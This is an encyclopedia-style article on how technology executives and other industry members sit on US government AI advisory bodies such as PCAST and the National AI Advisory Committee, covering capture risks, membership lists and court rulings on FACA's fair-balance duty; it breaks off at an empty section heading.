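# Industry representation on government AI advisory commissions and its effects on policy

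## What advisory commissions do and why companies sit on them

An advisory body is a commission, council, board or committee that recommends policy to government but cannot decide it. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 overview, *Federal Advisory Committees*, traces their use in the US to 1794, when George Washington appointed commissioners to look into the Whiskey Rebellion. In the past decade, several such bodies have advised the US government on artificial intelligence. Many of their members run, own or invest in companies that the advice affects, and people disagree about whether this improves the advice or biases it.

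Task forces, panels, working groups and conferences can all be advisory bodies, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) point out in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. FACA, the 1972 law that governs most federal advisory bodies, distinguishes them by their power. They can only make recommendations, while a regulator can issue binding rules or refuse a licence. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972) gives two transport regulators, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, as examples of bodies outside the definition, though either might have advisory committees of its own.

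A legislature or an official creates an advisory body, whereas a lobby group chooses its own members, funds itself and argues openly for their interests. The two can overlap, since some members sit on advisory bodies expressly to speak for an industry. In a 2010 memorandum, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), President Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory bodies, which suggests that some had been getting seats.

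An internal task force has only government employees, and adding a single outside member can be enough to bring it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). But officials who gather a dozen chief executives to hear each one's opinion have probably not created an advisory committee, because federal rules exempt groups that meet to give individual advice or exchange facts.

### Who creates them, and how many there are

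Congress can create an advisory body by statute, the president by directive, and an agency on its own authority. A president can close a presidential committee by rescinding the order that created it, but a committee that Congress established lasts as long as its statute provides. An agency that wants its own new committee must first explain to the General Services Administration, which administers the advisory committee system, why it needs one and why an existing committee or a public hearing would not meet that need. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that statutes required 58% of the 1,021 committees under FACA in fiscal year 2023, and presidential directives required 3%.

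Five American bodies recur in the history of AI advice:

- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which closed in 2021.
- The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a White House body that presidents set up afresh by executive order.
- The Defense Innovation Board, which began advising the secretary of defense on new technology and commercial practice in 2016.
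- The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the White House's AI office.
- The AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

In 2017 the US federal government had over 1,000 advisory committees with more than 75,000 members, according to *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020). Those members outnumbered political appointees in the executive branch by more than ten to one. The Congressional Research Service found that most members and meetings are part of grantmaking, so commissions that advise a government on a whole technology are unusual.

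The system has also shrunk. The Trump administration eliminated about 160 committees in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Since 1997, an average of 39 committees had closed each year while 47 were created. In July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, said more than 750 remained across 51 agencies.

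Industry panels closed along with scientific ones. The closures included a committee of fruit and vegetable growers and a forum where sellers of lithium-ion batteries talked to aircraft manufacturers. Industry may not have lost influence, because a company that loses its seat can still call the agency, and FACA does not require minutes of those calls.

### Why Congress passed a law about them

Congress passed FACA partly to keep track of advisory committees. In 1970, congressional investigators could not establish how many existed. The House committee estimated that there were between 2,600 and 3,200 advisory and interagency committees, and one agency gave its own total as 383, then 420, then 511.

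The other worry was who sat on them. The government had been planning a national inventory of industrial wastes, and officials discussed the draft questionnaire with the Advisory Council on Federal Reports, a group that national business organisations had formed at the budget office's request. Only industry representatives attended, with no one from conservation, clean water or consumer groups, so the businesses that would have to answer the questions were the only outsiders with a say in them. The committee warned that special interest groups "may use their membership on such bodies to promote their ..."

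FACA's remedy was a set of procedural rules. Each committee must have a charter and renew it every two years. Meetings and records are open to the public unless an exception applies, and membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed. Congress wrote in the statute's findings that advisory committees are "frequently a useful and beneficial means of furnishing expert advice," and it did not try to keep industry out of them.

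Congress also worried about advice being ignored. White House staff had refused to accept the final report of the National Commission on Urban Problems, which had cost $1.5 million. FACA now requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of any public report from a presidential advisory committee, what action to expect or why there will be none.

### What companies bring

Officials want company representatives on these commissions mainly because companies know things that the government does not. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), agencies struggle to hire and keep machine learning specialists, and even agencies that have them will not know how users behave with a product, how engineers adjust an algorithm once it is in service, or how a firm trades one risk against another. Little of this is written down where officials can read it. The problem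 is worst for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because only a handful of companies build them.

Practical experience also helps a committee find problems with a proposal before it becomes regulation. Someone who has run a testing programme can warn that a proposed audit would take six months, or that it would measure the wrong thing.

Companies also have to carry out much of what governments decide, and they will probably cooperate more willingly if they have been heard. James Benson, who works for a Californian table grape supplier and sat on the fruit and vegetable committee, told Bloomberg Government that members never expected the agriculture department to deal with everything they raised, "but at least they were listening." Such goodwill matters more where a government has no legal power to demand a company's test results.

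This advice costs the government very little. Some boards pay members about $200 per meeting day, and others cover only travel. The astrophysicist Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired a NASA committee that the agency has since closed, said in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* that she and her colleagues volunteered because they loved astrophysics and NASA. Executives may have equally simple reasons, but they may also want prestige or a chance to get to know the officials who buy products and write rules. Low pay is consistent with all of these motives, so it doesn't show that members are disinterested.

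Officials set up advisory commissions partly to learn what they don't know, but they have other reasons too. Feinstein and Hemel studied sixteen cabinet-level agencies over two decades and found that political appointees created and convened committees more often when they disagreed with their own civil servants. An outside panel gives an appointee a second source of expertise, quite possibly one closer to the appointee's own views. For example, a technology executive may be on a defence board partly because the secretary already wants the Pentagon to behave more like a technology company.

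### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that members favour their own firms. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (Gage, 1977) describes a committee that advised the US Coast Guard against requiring double bottoms on large oil tankers, a design that reduces spills when a ship runs aground. Its members came exclusively from the oil industry, the shipping industry and the federal government, and its recommendations went almost unchanged into a proposed rule. The committee may have been right about the engineering, but shipowners would have paid for the double bottoms and there was no outside member with a reason to argue for them, so its conclusion is weak evidence for or against the design.

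Members can also shape advice well before any vote by defining the problem. Dickinson argues that dominant technology firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices and present them as best practice. A rule that requires every developer to do what the largest one already does may be expensive for a small rival but adds almost no expense for the largest. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of framing in a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach traces how their accounts of what AI had done and would do favoured particular forms of governance. Hearings are not advisory bodies, and a close reading of transcripts cannot establish what senators would have thought otherwise. Still, members of a commission that meets privately for two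 years have far more time to frame a problem than a witness at an afternoon hearing.

Companies also benefit from learning early what the government is considering, even if their advisers persuade no one on the commission. An adviser who learns in March that a department is considering a certain kind of system has a fair idea of what her company should be building by autumn. Open meetings reduce this advantage because competitors can listen too.

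### Three kinds of capture

The worst outcome is usually called capture, the steering of public decisions toward an industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he wrote that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry." But a policy that a company asked for may also be good for the public. To show capture, a critic has to show both that the industry did better and that the public did worse, and it is usually harder to show that the public did worse.

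Capture can work through material reward even when no one decides to cheat. Suppose a commission must advise a ministry on whether to rent computing power or build its own data centre, and the chair owns shares in a company that rents out computing power. She honestly believes renting is cheaper. She reads the studies that disagree with her three times, looking for mistakes, but reads the ones that agree only once.

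Industry influence can also work through control of information. Suppose a council wants to know how often AI models help people with dangerous chemistry, and only two developers have the records. Both accurately report their test results for two kinds of misuse. Neither has tested for a third kind, so the council doesn't hear about it and recommends rules for only the first two.

Or the members may share an outlook. Suppose the army asks eight engineers how it should adopt AI. None of them has any money invested, but all of them made their careers at companies where shipping late was the worst thing that could happen. They write forty pages on how to buy faster and never discuss whether there are jobs the army should not give to AI.

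Good character is not much of a safeguard, because nobody in these examples lies or breaks a confidence. Each case also needs a different remedy. Making the chair sell her shares would help the commission. The engineers have no shares to sell, so their panel needs a member who finds its assumptions strange. The council needs staff who can run their own tests.

Accusations of capture come from opposite political directions. Dickinson wants fewer laws written specially for technology, so he uses capture to argue against regulating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats it as a reason to avoid a central AI regulator, while accepting that the process "need not be a corrupt one." Other researchers fear that companies will weaken rules the public needs. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed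 17 experts about what capture of AI policy would look like and how companies might cause it, though they also call industry participation an important part of policymaking. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go further and see a threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed news articles around large global AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but much poorer evidence of how often they succeed.

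### From appointment to uptake

Advice passes through five stages, and commercial interests can influence it at any of them. The first is appointment, when the members are chosen. Disclosure and recusal rules then determine which interests members must report and when they must withdraw. In the third stage, deliberation, members hear evidence and debate it, usually with help from staff who do much of the drafting. They agree on recommendations in the fourth. The final stage is uptake, when a recommendation is adopted in a law, budget, regulation or executive order.

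Advisory commissions can have considerable influence on policy even though they have no power to decide anything. Feinstein and Hemel cite a drinking water council that played a part in the government's 2001 decision to cut the permitted level of arsenic from fifty parts per billion to ten. But in one of their case studies, career staff at the immigration enforcement agency thwarted the reforms sought by an advisory committee on family detention.

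Influence is hardest to prove at this last stage. A company whose executive sits on a commission may also be lobbying Congress for the same measure through its trade association. Officials may have wanted the measure all along and picked advisers who would recommend it. So even when a law matches a commission's recommendation, the match doesn't show that the commission changed anyone's mind.

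## Who chooses the members and whom they choose

An official who wants a particular recommendation can often get it by choosing the right advisers, without telling them what to write. Suppose a minister is considering licences for AI developers and can find a hundred qualified people, sixty in favour and forty against. She can fill a panel of ten entirely with supporters or entirely with opponents, and every member will be qualified.

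In the US, the official who receives the advice often appoints the advisers. The president appoints the members of PCAST, and the secretary of commerce appoints the National AI Advisory Committee. Feinstein and Hemel point out that agency heads can also dismiss a member or a whole committee at will. In *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, Riddle (2026) reported for NPR that the government had dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since President Trump took office.

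### Committees lean toward the president's party

Feinstein and Hemel measured how far appointments follow party lines. They took a random sample of more than a thousand people who had served on committees over 21 years and four administrations, and used each person's campaign donations to estimate their politics. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although FACA requires a fair balance of viewpoints. Members' politics depended much less on Congress, whether the current one or the one that had created the committee.

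This can happen without officials screening candidates by party. A conservative economist may turn down an invitation from a Democratic administration, or never apply. Either way, the president hears from a friendlier group than a random draw of experts would provide.

Appointees of both parties turn to advisory committees when they disagree with their own career staff. Democratic administrations relied more on committees at agencies with relatively conservative staff, such as the Pentagon, and Republican administrations at agencies with liberal staff, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Feinstein and Hemel call the advisers a "shallow state" because they come and go with elections, while the civil servants of the "deep state" stay for decades.

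They add four case studies, and in two of them the appointees used a committee to get their way over career staff. One was a Pentagon committee on women in the armed services under President Clinton. The other advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on childhood lead poisoning under President George W. Bush. In 2002 it was due to consider whether to lower the blood lead level considered a cause for concern in children. *Turning Lead into Gold* (2002), a report by the staff of Representative Edward Markey, a Democrat, described how the health department had rejected specialists whom the CDC's staff proposed and had picked people with ties to the lead industry. The CDC did not lower the threshold until 2012.

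An eligibility rule can shape a committee's membership much as choosing members by name does. Feinstein and Hemel's last case is the EPA's clean air committee in Trump's first term, whose outcome was still open when they wrote. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, the EPA's administrator, barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on the agency's committees. He presented this as a rule against conflicts of interest, and a grant can make a scientist reluctant to annoy the agency. But university researchers depend on grants far more than industry scientists do, so the rule shifted the committees' membership toward industry.

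Political donations are a poor guide to members' commercial interests. They give no information about people who never donate, and some executives give to whichever party is in power. Two members may support the same candidate even if one owns shares in a chip maker and the other teaches history. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, has served on PCAST under both Biden and Trump. Donation records would probably show the rest of the council moving to the right without revealing that AMD's chief executive served under both presidents.

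### What a seat is worth to a company

Executives give up time to serve on committees, so they presumably benefit, but the value of a seat is hard to measure. Lee and You, in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking*, approached the problem indirectly by looking at what companies do once a former employee works at an agency.

Lee and You studied the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements and has its own advisory committees. They listed everyone who worked there between 1997 and 2017 and traced their earlier careers. For each company and year, they counted the company's former employees in the office. When that number rose, the company took part in fewer of the office's advisory committees and spent less on lobbying.

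Companies also cut their lobbying, which they control more fully than whether they get a committee seat. If only the seats had declined, officials might have been keeping their old employers at a distance to avoid embarrassment.

Lee and You argue that companies take part mainly to deliver detailed information. In one filing, a maker of electrical connectors listed the exact eight-digit product codes on which it opposed new tariffs. An official who used to work for the company already knows which products matter and why, so the company can get the same result with less effort. The decline was larger for the former employees one would expect to be most useful: those with a law degree, a legal or industry post or a higher starting salary, and those whose politics were close to the office's midpoint.

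If this is right, a seat is worth most to a company that has nobody inside the government, and a fall in the number of industry seats is weak evidence that industry has lost influence. But the study measured participation, and a company that participates less because it is getting the policies it wants looks the same in the data as one that participates less because it has less to gain. Lee and You mention a formal model by Hübert, Rezaee and Colner in which the skills of officials hired from industry make the government better at developing policy and so strengthen it against companies.

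A company may also benefit from a seat someone else holds. Lee and You cite a 2001 study of the EPA by Balla and Wright, who found that applicants were more likely to serve on an advisory committee if interest groups actively lobbying Congress endorsed them.

I expect the trade findings to apply only loosely to a White House council, because it deals more with broad policy than with product codes.

 

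When Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined PCAST in 2026, Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, was already advising the White House on AI. Even a firm with such a connection may value the prestige and access to the president that a seat brings.

### PCAST in 2021 and 2026

PCAST's membership can change almost completely from one president to the next. Biden named 30 members in September 2021. Most were university scientists and engineers, such as the chemist Frances Arnold and the mathematician Terence Tao. Four worked for companies with a large stake in AI: Su at AMD, Bill Dally at Nvidia, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Phil Venables at Google.

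That council had more links to industry than its members' job titles show. John Dabiri, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, was also a director of Nvidia, so two of the thirty members had a formal role at the company. Andrea Goldsmith, then Princeton's dean of engineering, sat on the board of Intel.

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 and named his first 13 members on 25 March 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump names tech executives to PCAST to shape federal tech science policy* lists them. Twelve are executives or investors, and the other, John Martinis, is a university physicist.

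| Member | Main position | Stake in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | His firm's funds own shares in AI companies |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | Large shareholder in Google's parent company, which builds the Gemini models |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair, Oracle | Oracle rents computing power to AI developers |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | Dell sells servers for AI data centres |
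| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Oklo plans to sell nuclear power to data centres |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase | Best known for cryptocurrency businesses and investments |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Oracle's largest individual shareholder |
| David Friedberg | Investor; chief executive, Ohalo Genetics | Technology investments; his main company breeds plants |
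| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Co-founded a quantum computing company |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Google has invested in the company and agreed to buy power from it |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | AMD sells AI chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Meta builds AI models and data centres |

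Ten of the thirteen members have money in AI models or in the chips, servers, computing time and electricity that the models need. The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who received ethics waivers to work on AI policy. Sacks hosts a podcast with Friedberg.

Industry members dominated Trump's first-term council too, but they came from more parts of the economy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Appointment* names seven members. Six worked for companies, among them Bank of America, the chemical maker Dow and the household products firm SC Johnson, and the seventh was a chemist at Berkeley. One of the six, Darío Gil of IBM, later became the Energy Department's under secretary for science, so members can also go on to jobs inside government.

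Even within the AI industry, the 2026 list is selective. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) noted that Trump had left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody from Anthropic or Microsoft is on it either. These companies disagree about policy. For example, Nvidia, whose chief executive is on the council, has pressed for permission to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls.

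Critics mostly complained about the lack of scientists. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, wrote for the American Institute of Physics that university scientists were "nearly absent." Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) made the same complaint but noted that nine seats were still empty. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, counted one physicist, Martinis.

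Some of this criticism understates the members' expertise. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to its *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Mumgaard has a doctorate in plasma physics and DeWitte has one in nuclear engineering. The council has a lot of technical expertise, but it is short of people whose wealth doesn't depend on AI spending. It also has no physician, climate scientist or education researcher, although a science council might be expected to cover those fields.

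The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) gives the council the job of promoting American innovation and competitiveness in emerging technologies, which helps to explain the choice of members. People who have built large technology companies are obvious candidates for that job, and few professors know what it takes to connect a data centre to the grid. But the same document promised up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, and one academic among thirteen members only weakly fulfils that promise.

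### The AI task force and the cancelled meeting

The White House's new AI task force formally adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). PCAST was to advise the task force, which includes cabinet officials, Trump appointees and White House staff (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). That advice could directly affect the businesses of PCAST's members.

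If the council recommended a limit on the largest training runs, Nvidia and AMD might sell fewer chips, Oracle might rent out less computing power, and Google and Meta might have to change their plans. None of the thirteen members studies AI risk for a living. Andreessen had already written in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

The council could still give the task force useful advice. Google and Meta have tested their own models for dangerous abilities, and Huang and Su know better than most officials whether a proposed control on chips would work. The members might even support some rules, especially ones their companies already follow. Their recommendations would be more credible when they cost the members money than when they saved them money.

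Biden's council is a useful comparison because academics have interests too. In 2023 it set up a working group on generative AI under Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. The group's report, *Supercharging Research* (2024), was mainly about AI as a tool for science and called for researchers to have wider access to computing power and data. One would expect university scientists to ask for this, though it may well be good policy.

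AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), the physics institute's newsletter, announced that Trump's council, PCAST, would hold its first meeting that week, more than seven months after the appointments. The administration then canceled the meeting, scheduled for Friday 6 November, according to an Energy Department spokesperson cited by Sunil. The department's website briefly listed 13 November as the new date, but the department retracted that by email.

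The administration cancelled the tech panel's session and withdrew the only replacement date it had published, so "cancelled" is more accurate than "postponed". *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) uses both "cancels" and "delay". The White House did not respond when asked for the reason, according to a Chinese-language report, 华尔街见闻's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026). Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, and Democrats had just done well in the midterm elections after a campaign in which data centres were unpopular. Either might have made a televised meeting of AI billionaires unattractive, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

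华尔街见闻 reported that it was unclear when the council would meet instead. All the members Sunil named in November were on the March list, so those names don't suggest that the White House had used the empty seats to add scientists.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Feinstein and Hemel suggest that Congress could get more out of advisory committees by writing more specific membership criteria into law. For PCAST, Trump's executive order requires only that members have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation," as quoted in the American Educational Research Association's notice *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). Congress was more specific about the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which requires the secretary of commerce to draw members from universities,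 companies in different sectors, federal laboratories and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights organisations.

The Commerce Department announced 27 members of the committee in April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and another, Victoria Espinel, ran a software trade association. Seven were academics, and the other seven came from non-profit groups and the labour federation AFL-CIO. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, was chair, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, was vice-chair.

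Industry therefore had just under half the seats, far less than on the 2026 PCAST, and the committee included a trade unionist and critics of the large technology companies. The law sets no quotas, however, and nobody on the first list worked for a federal laboratory or a disability rights organisation. The industry members' interests also differed. Navrina Singh's company, Credo AI, sells software that helps businesses comply with AI rules, so it could gain from regulation that a model developer would rather avoid.

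In its first report, in May 2023, the committee asked the government to encourage use of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also asked for clearer leadership on AI in government and a shared computing resource for researchers. Large companies had little reason to object to any of this. The industry members may have steered the committee away from binding rules, or most members may have thought such rules premature only months after ChatGPT appeared. The statute also required a separate subcommittee, which advised on police use of AI.

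The first members' three-year terms ran out in 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has replaced them or whether the committee still meets. The committee continues to exist under the statute, but the secretary can leave it without members by appointing nobody.

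## The legal duty to balance membership

FACA requires a fair balance of viewpoints and functions on a committee, and it requires that the committee's advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest." Congress moved the act into chapter 10 of Title 5 of the US Code in December 2022 (Stuessy and Marchsteiner), so these duties are now at 5 U.S.C. 1004(b)(2) and (b)(3). Older court opinions call them sections 5(b)(2) and 5(b)(3).

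Judges have disagreed for nearly forty years about whether a court can consider a complaint that an advisory council's membership is unbalanced. An ordinary reader of the law might conclude that it bars a council on AI from consisting almost entirely of AI executives.

### What the statute leaves open

FACA does not specify which points of view must be balanced. Two executives may disagree about selling chips to China but agree that AI developers should not need a licence, so appointing both would give a council a range of views on exports but not on licensing. The requirement to balance membership in terms of the committee's functions is slightly more specific, because the charter has to describe the committee's job, but the agency seeking the advice often writes the charter.

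Walters (2012), in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, describes a more exact Senate bill, which would have reserved a third of the seats for people from outside industry. The Senate dropped the formula, and the final wording was closer to a House bill's "fair representation of different viewpoints." The committee that reconciled the two bills explained many of its compromises but did not mention this one.

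Agencies filled part of the gap with membership balance plans. When an agency set up a committee on its own authority, the General Services Administration required a plan showing that the agency would consider a cross-section of qualified people who were affected by the committee's work or interested in it. For committees that Congress or the president requires, the drafters of the statute or order are supposed to address balance in the text.

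The plan for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, shows how specific these documents can be. It lists the kinds of expertise members need, such as experience using vaccines or knowledge of how companies develop them. It also describes the desired mix of specialties, including paediatrics, nursing and consumer issues, and names the organisations to email for candidates.

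Federal rules stopped requiring membership balance plans on 16 December 2025. They still direct agencies to consider whom a committee's recommendations might affect and to "conduct broad outreach", but they no longer include guidance on how to reach those groups.

### Three judges on food safety

The disagreement among judges began with a committee on bacteria in food. The Department of Agriculture had given it 18 members: six from the food industry, six from federal agencies, two academics, two researchers at private firms and two state officials. Public Citizen and others sued because the committee had no consumer representative with public health expertise. They lost in 1989 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, but the three judges wrote three different opinions.

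Judge Laurence Silberman thought that courts should not hear such cases. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which people usually sue federal agencies, excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Courts apply that exclusion when a statute gives them no meaningful standard for judging the decision. Silberman argued that the possible points of view on any issue are "virtually infinite", so choosing which ones to balance is a political judgment. Even the plaintiffs' modest request for a "consumer representative" raised this problem. People usually use that term for someone who wants more regulation, but an economist who thinks regulation raises food prices also has a theory of what is good for consumers.

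Judge Daniel Friedman would have allowed courts to hear some claims that a committee was unbalanced. He thought that a highly technical committee could be fairly balanced without a consumer advocate, and he contrasted the committee in this case with one on which industry alone had met officials. Judge Harry Edwards thought that courts could enforce the balance requirement. He argued that judges routinely apply vague statutes and that a duty doesn't have to be mathematically precise to be enforceable.

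The case settled little because there was no majority on the main question. Walters found that district judges in Washington nevertheless regularly followed Silberman and dismissed later suits. In one of those suits, from 1994, the judge gave little attention to the statute's quite detailed instructions, which called for at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian.

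An earlier ruling by the same appeals court may be more useful to a government that wants an industry panel. In 1983 the court upheld President Reagan's private survey of federal costs, a committee drawn entirely from business. Reagan had asked for people who knew how to manage large organisations cheaply, and the court agreed that business leaders fitted that job. An agency can therefore defend a one-sided membership by giving the committee a task that calls for one group's expertise.

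### Diesel exhaust and public land

Industry has also used the balance requirement. In the 1990s the government's workplace safety institute planned to study diesel exhaust in mines and asked its board of scientific advisers to review the work. Mining interests, including Cargill, feared the study would lead to needlessly strict rules. They sued to stop the institute from relying on the board.

The Fifth Circuit held in 1999 that courts can enforce both halves of the requirement, balance in functions and balance in points of view. It judged the first by whether the members had the expertise for their current job, because otherwise an agency could appoint a committee for one task and then give it another. For the second, it wanted challengers to produce some initial evidence of bias. It then gave the institute considerable discretion and ruled against the companies. The court said that reviewing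 science was "politically neutral and technocratic", so the board did not need mine managers.

Walters calls this reasoning flippant because the study had direct implications for mine regulation. His criticism has some merit, but the court's distinction between checking a study and recommending a policy is sensible. It could help someone challenging an AI council whose job is to recommend policy.

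The Tenth Circuit had an easier case in 2004, involving three councils that advised on public land. The Bureau of Land Management's regulations divided the councils' possible members into three groups: commercial interests (such as grazing, timber and mining) and outdoor recreation; environmental and historical organisations; and elected officials, academics and representatives of Indian tribes. The regulations required balanced representation from each group and offered model ways to achieve it. The court held that it could review whether the bureau had followed its regulations.

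### Trade committees without public health members

The longest dispute over industry seats concerns trade. *Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees* (Simmons, 2014) describes 16 committees that advise American trade negotiators, each covering a sector such as steel or textiles. Their members can read draft treaty texts that the public cannot see.

The eligibility rules excluded many people who worked for environmental or labour groups. A member had to represent an American organisation that traded internationally and made a product or provided a service, or an association of such organisations. The trade office was allowed, but not required, to appoint someone from a non-governmental organisation.

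In 1999 a federal judge in Washington state ordered the trade office to try in good faith to put at least one qualified environmental representative on each committee on forest products. Health groups hoped for a similar result when they asked for a public health member on six other committees, including those for consumer goods and information technology. The trade office did not reply, and the groups sued.

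The plaintiffs lost in *Cpath v. Office of US Trade*, where Smith (2008) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that neither FACA nor the Trade Act of 1974 gave the court a standard to apply. The Trade Act called for the committees to represent all the industry, labour, agricultural and service interests in a sector "insofar as is practicable", and a judge had no way to tell when adding someone was practicable. The opinion adopted much of Silberman's reasoning.

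Smith called the holding narrow and left open whether courts could review balance under other statutes. He distinguished the public land case because regulations had specified the councils' composition. In practice, a challenger in the Ninth Circuit probably needs a statute, regulation or similar document that sets more specific standards for membership than FACA does.

This gives agencies a reason to be vague. Walters points out that an agency that states exactly which interests a committee needs gives its critics a standard to sue under, while an agency that promises only diverse views is much safer. Balance plans are no longer compulsory, which probably makes this worse because judges will have fewer documents to compare a committee against.

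Excluded groups could advise elsewhere in the trade system, which had separate committees for labour and for the environment, but negotiators relied on the industry committees for detailed advice about particular trade barriers. Simmons would give advisers elsewhere in the system more information through existing channels, without necessarily changing who sits on the industry committees.

### The rulings of 2020

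Challengers did better in 2020, in two appeals over the EPA's ban on advisers who held its research grants. In one, the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in Boston, a district judge dismissed the case, and the First Circuit revived it. The First Circuit accepted that an agency could strike "many different balances" on a committee, but held that judges could still ask whether the balance was fair for the committee's functions.

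The D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency a few weeks later, in a case brought by Physicians for Social Responsibility. The court relied mainly on a different principle, that an agency must explain a change of policy. The agency had long treated grant-holders as acceptable advisers under the ethics rules and had not properly explained why it changed its position. A judge can make that finding without deciding what a balanced committee looks like, so challengers can use this argument to avoid Silberman's objection.

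Later that year John Bates, a district judge in Washington, ruled against a presidential commission on law enforcement whose members all came from that field. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, had brought the suit. Bates reasoned that Congress had passed FACA "to constrain executive discretion" and so had probably not meant to stop courts from enforcing it. Judges in Washington are evidently not bound to follow Silberman. But the commission was an extreme case, because it had a broad mandate to study policing and included no defence lawyers or members of civil rights groups.

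### The vaccine committee

The most forceful ruling so far came in 2026, in a case that did not concern an excess of industry members. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee on 9 June 2025 and announced the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued.

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended 13 of the new appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the committee probably broke the law. The charter called for people who knew about vaccines, and at most six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with them. Murphy accepted that many of the others were experts in their own fields, but expertise in psychiatry or transplant surgery did not meet the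 charter's requirement.

Kennedy's selection process also counted against him. Appointments had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a steering committee review. Kennedy's took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. The health department published no notice inviting nominations and gave no reason for departing from its own procedures. Murphy used the committee's balance plan as a guide even though federal rules no longer required such a plan.

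This was a preliminary ruling on an incomplete record, and it rested mostly on functions. A judge can fairly easily compare a list of members with a charter that mentions vaccines, but Murphy did not have to decide the much harder question of whether a group of well-qualified people has too narrow an outlook. He also left aside the claim that Kennedy had inappropriately influenced the committee's advice, so the ruling gives no guidance on how a court should apply FACA's second duty.

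The order suspending appointments to the vaccine committee may not survive appeal. *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) repeated the government's position that a court should suspend only as many appointments as it takes to cure an imbalance. The First Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the government's lawyer complained that the committee could not meet because a judge might also block any new members. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, one of the judges could not tell what authority the order rested on. The order's last lines cite a statute for suspending a revised vaccine schedule but none for suspending the appointments. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

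### Reviewing what a committee discussed

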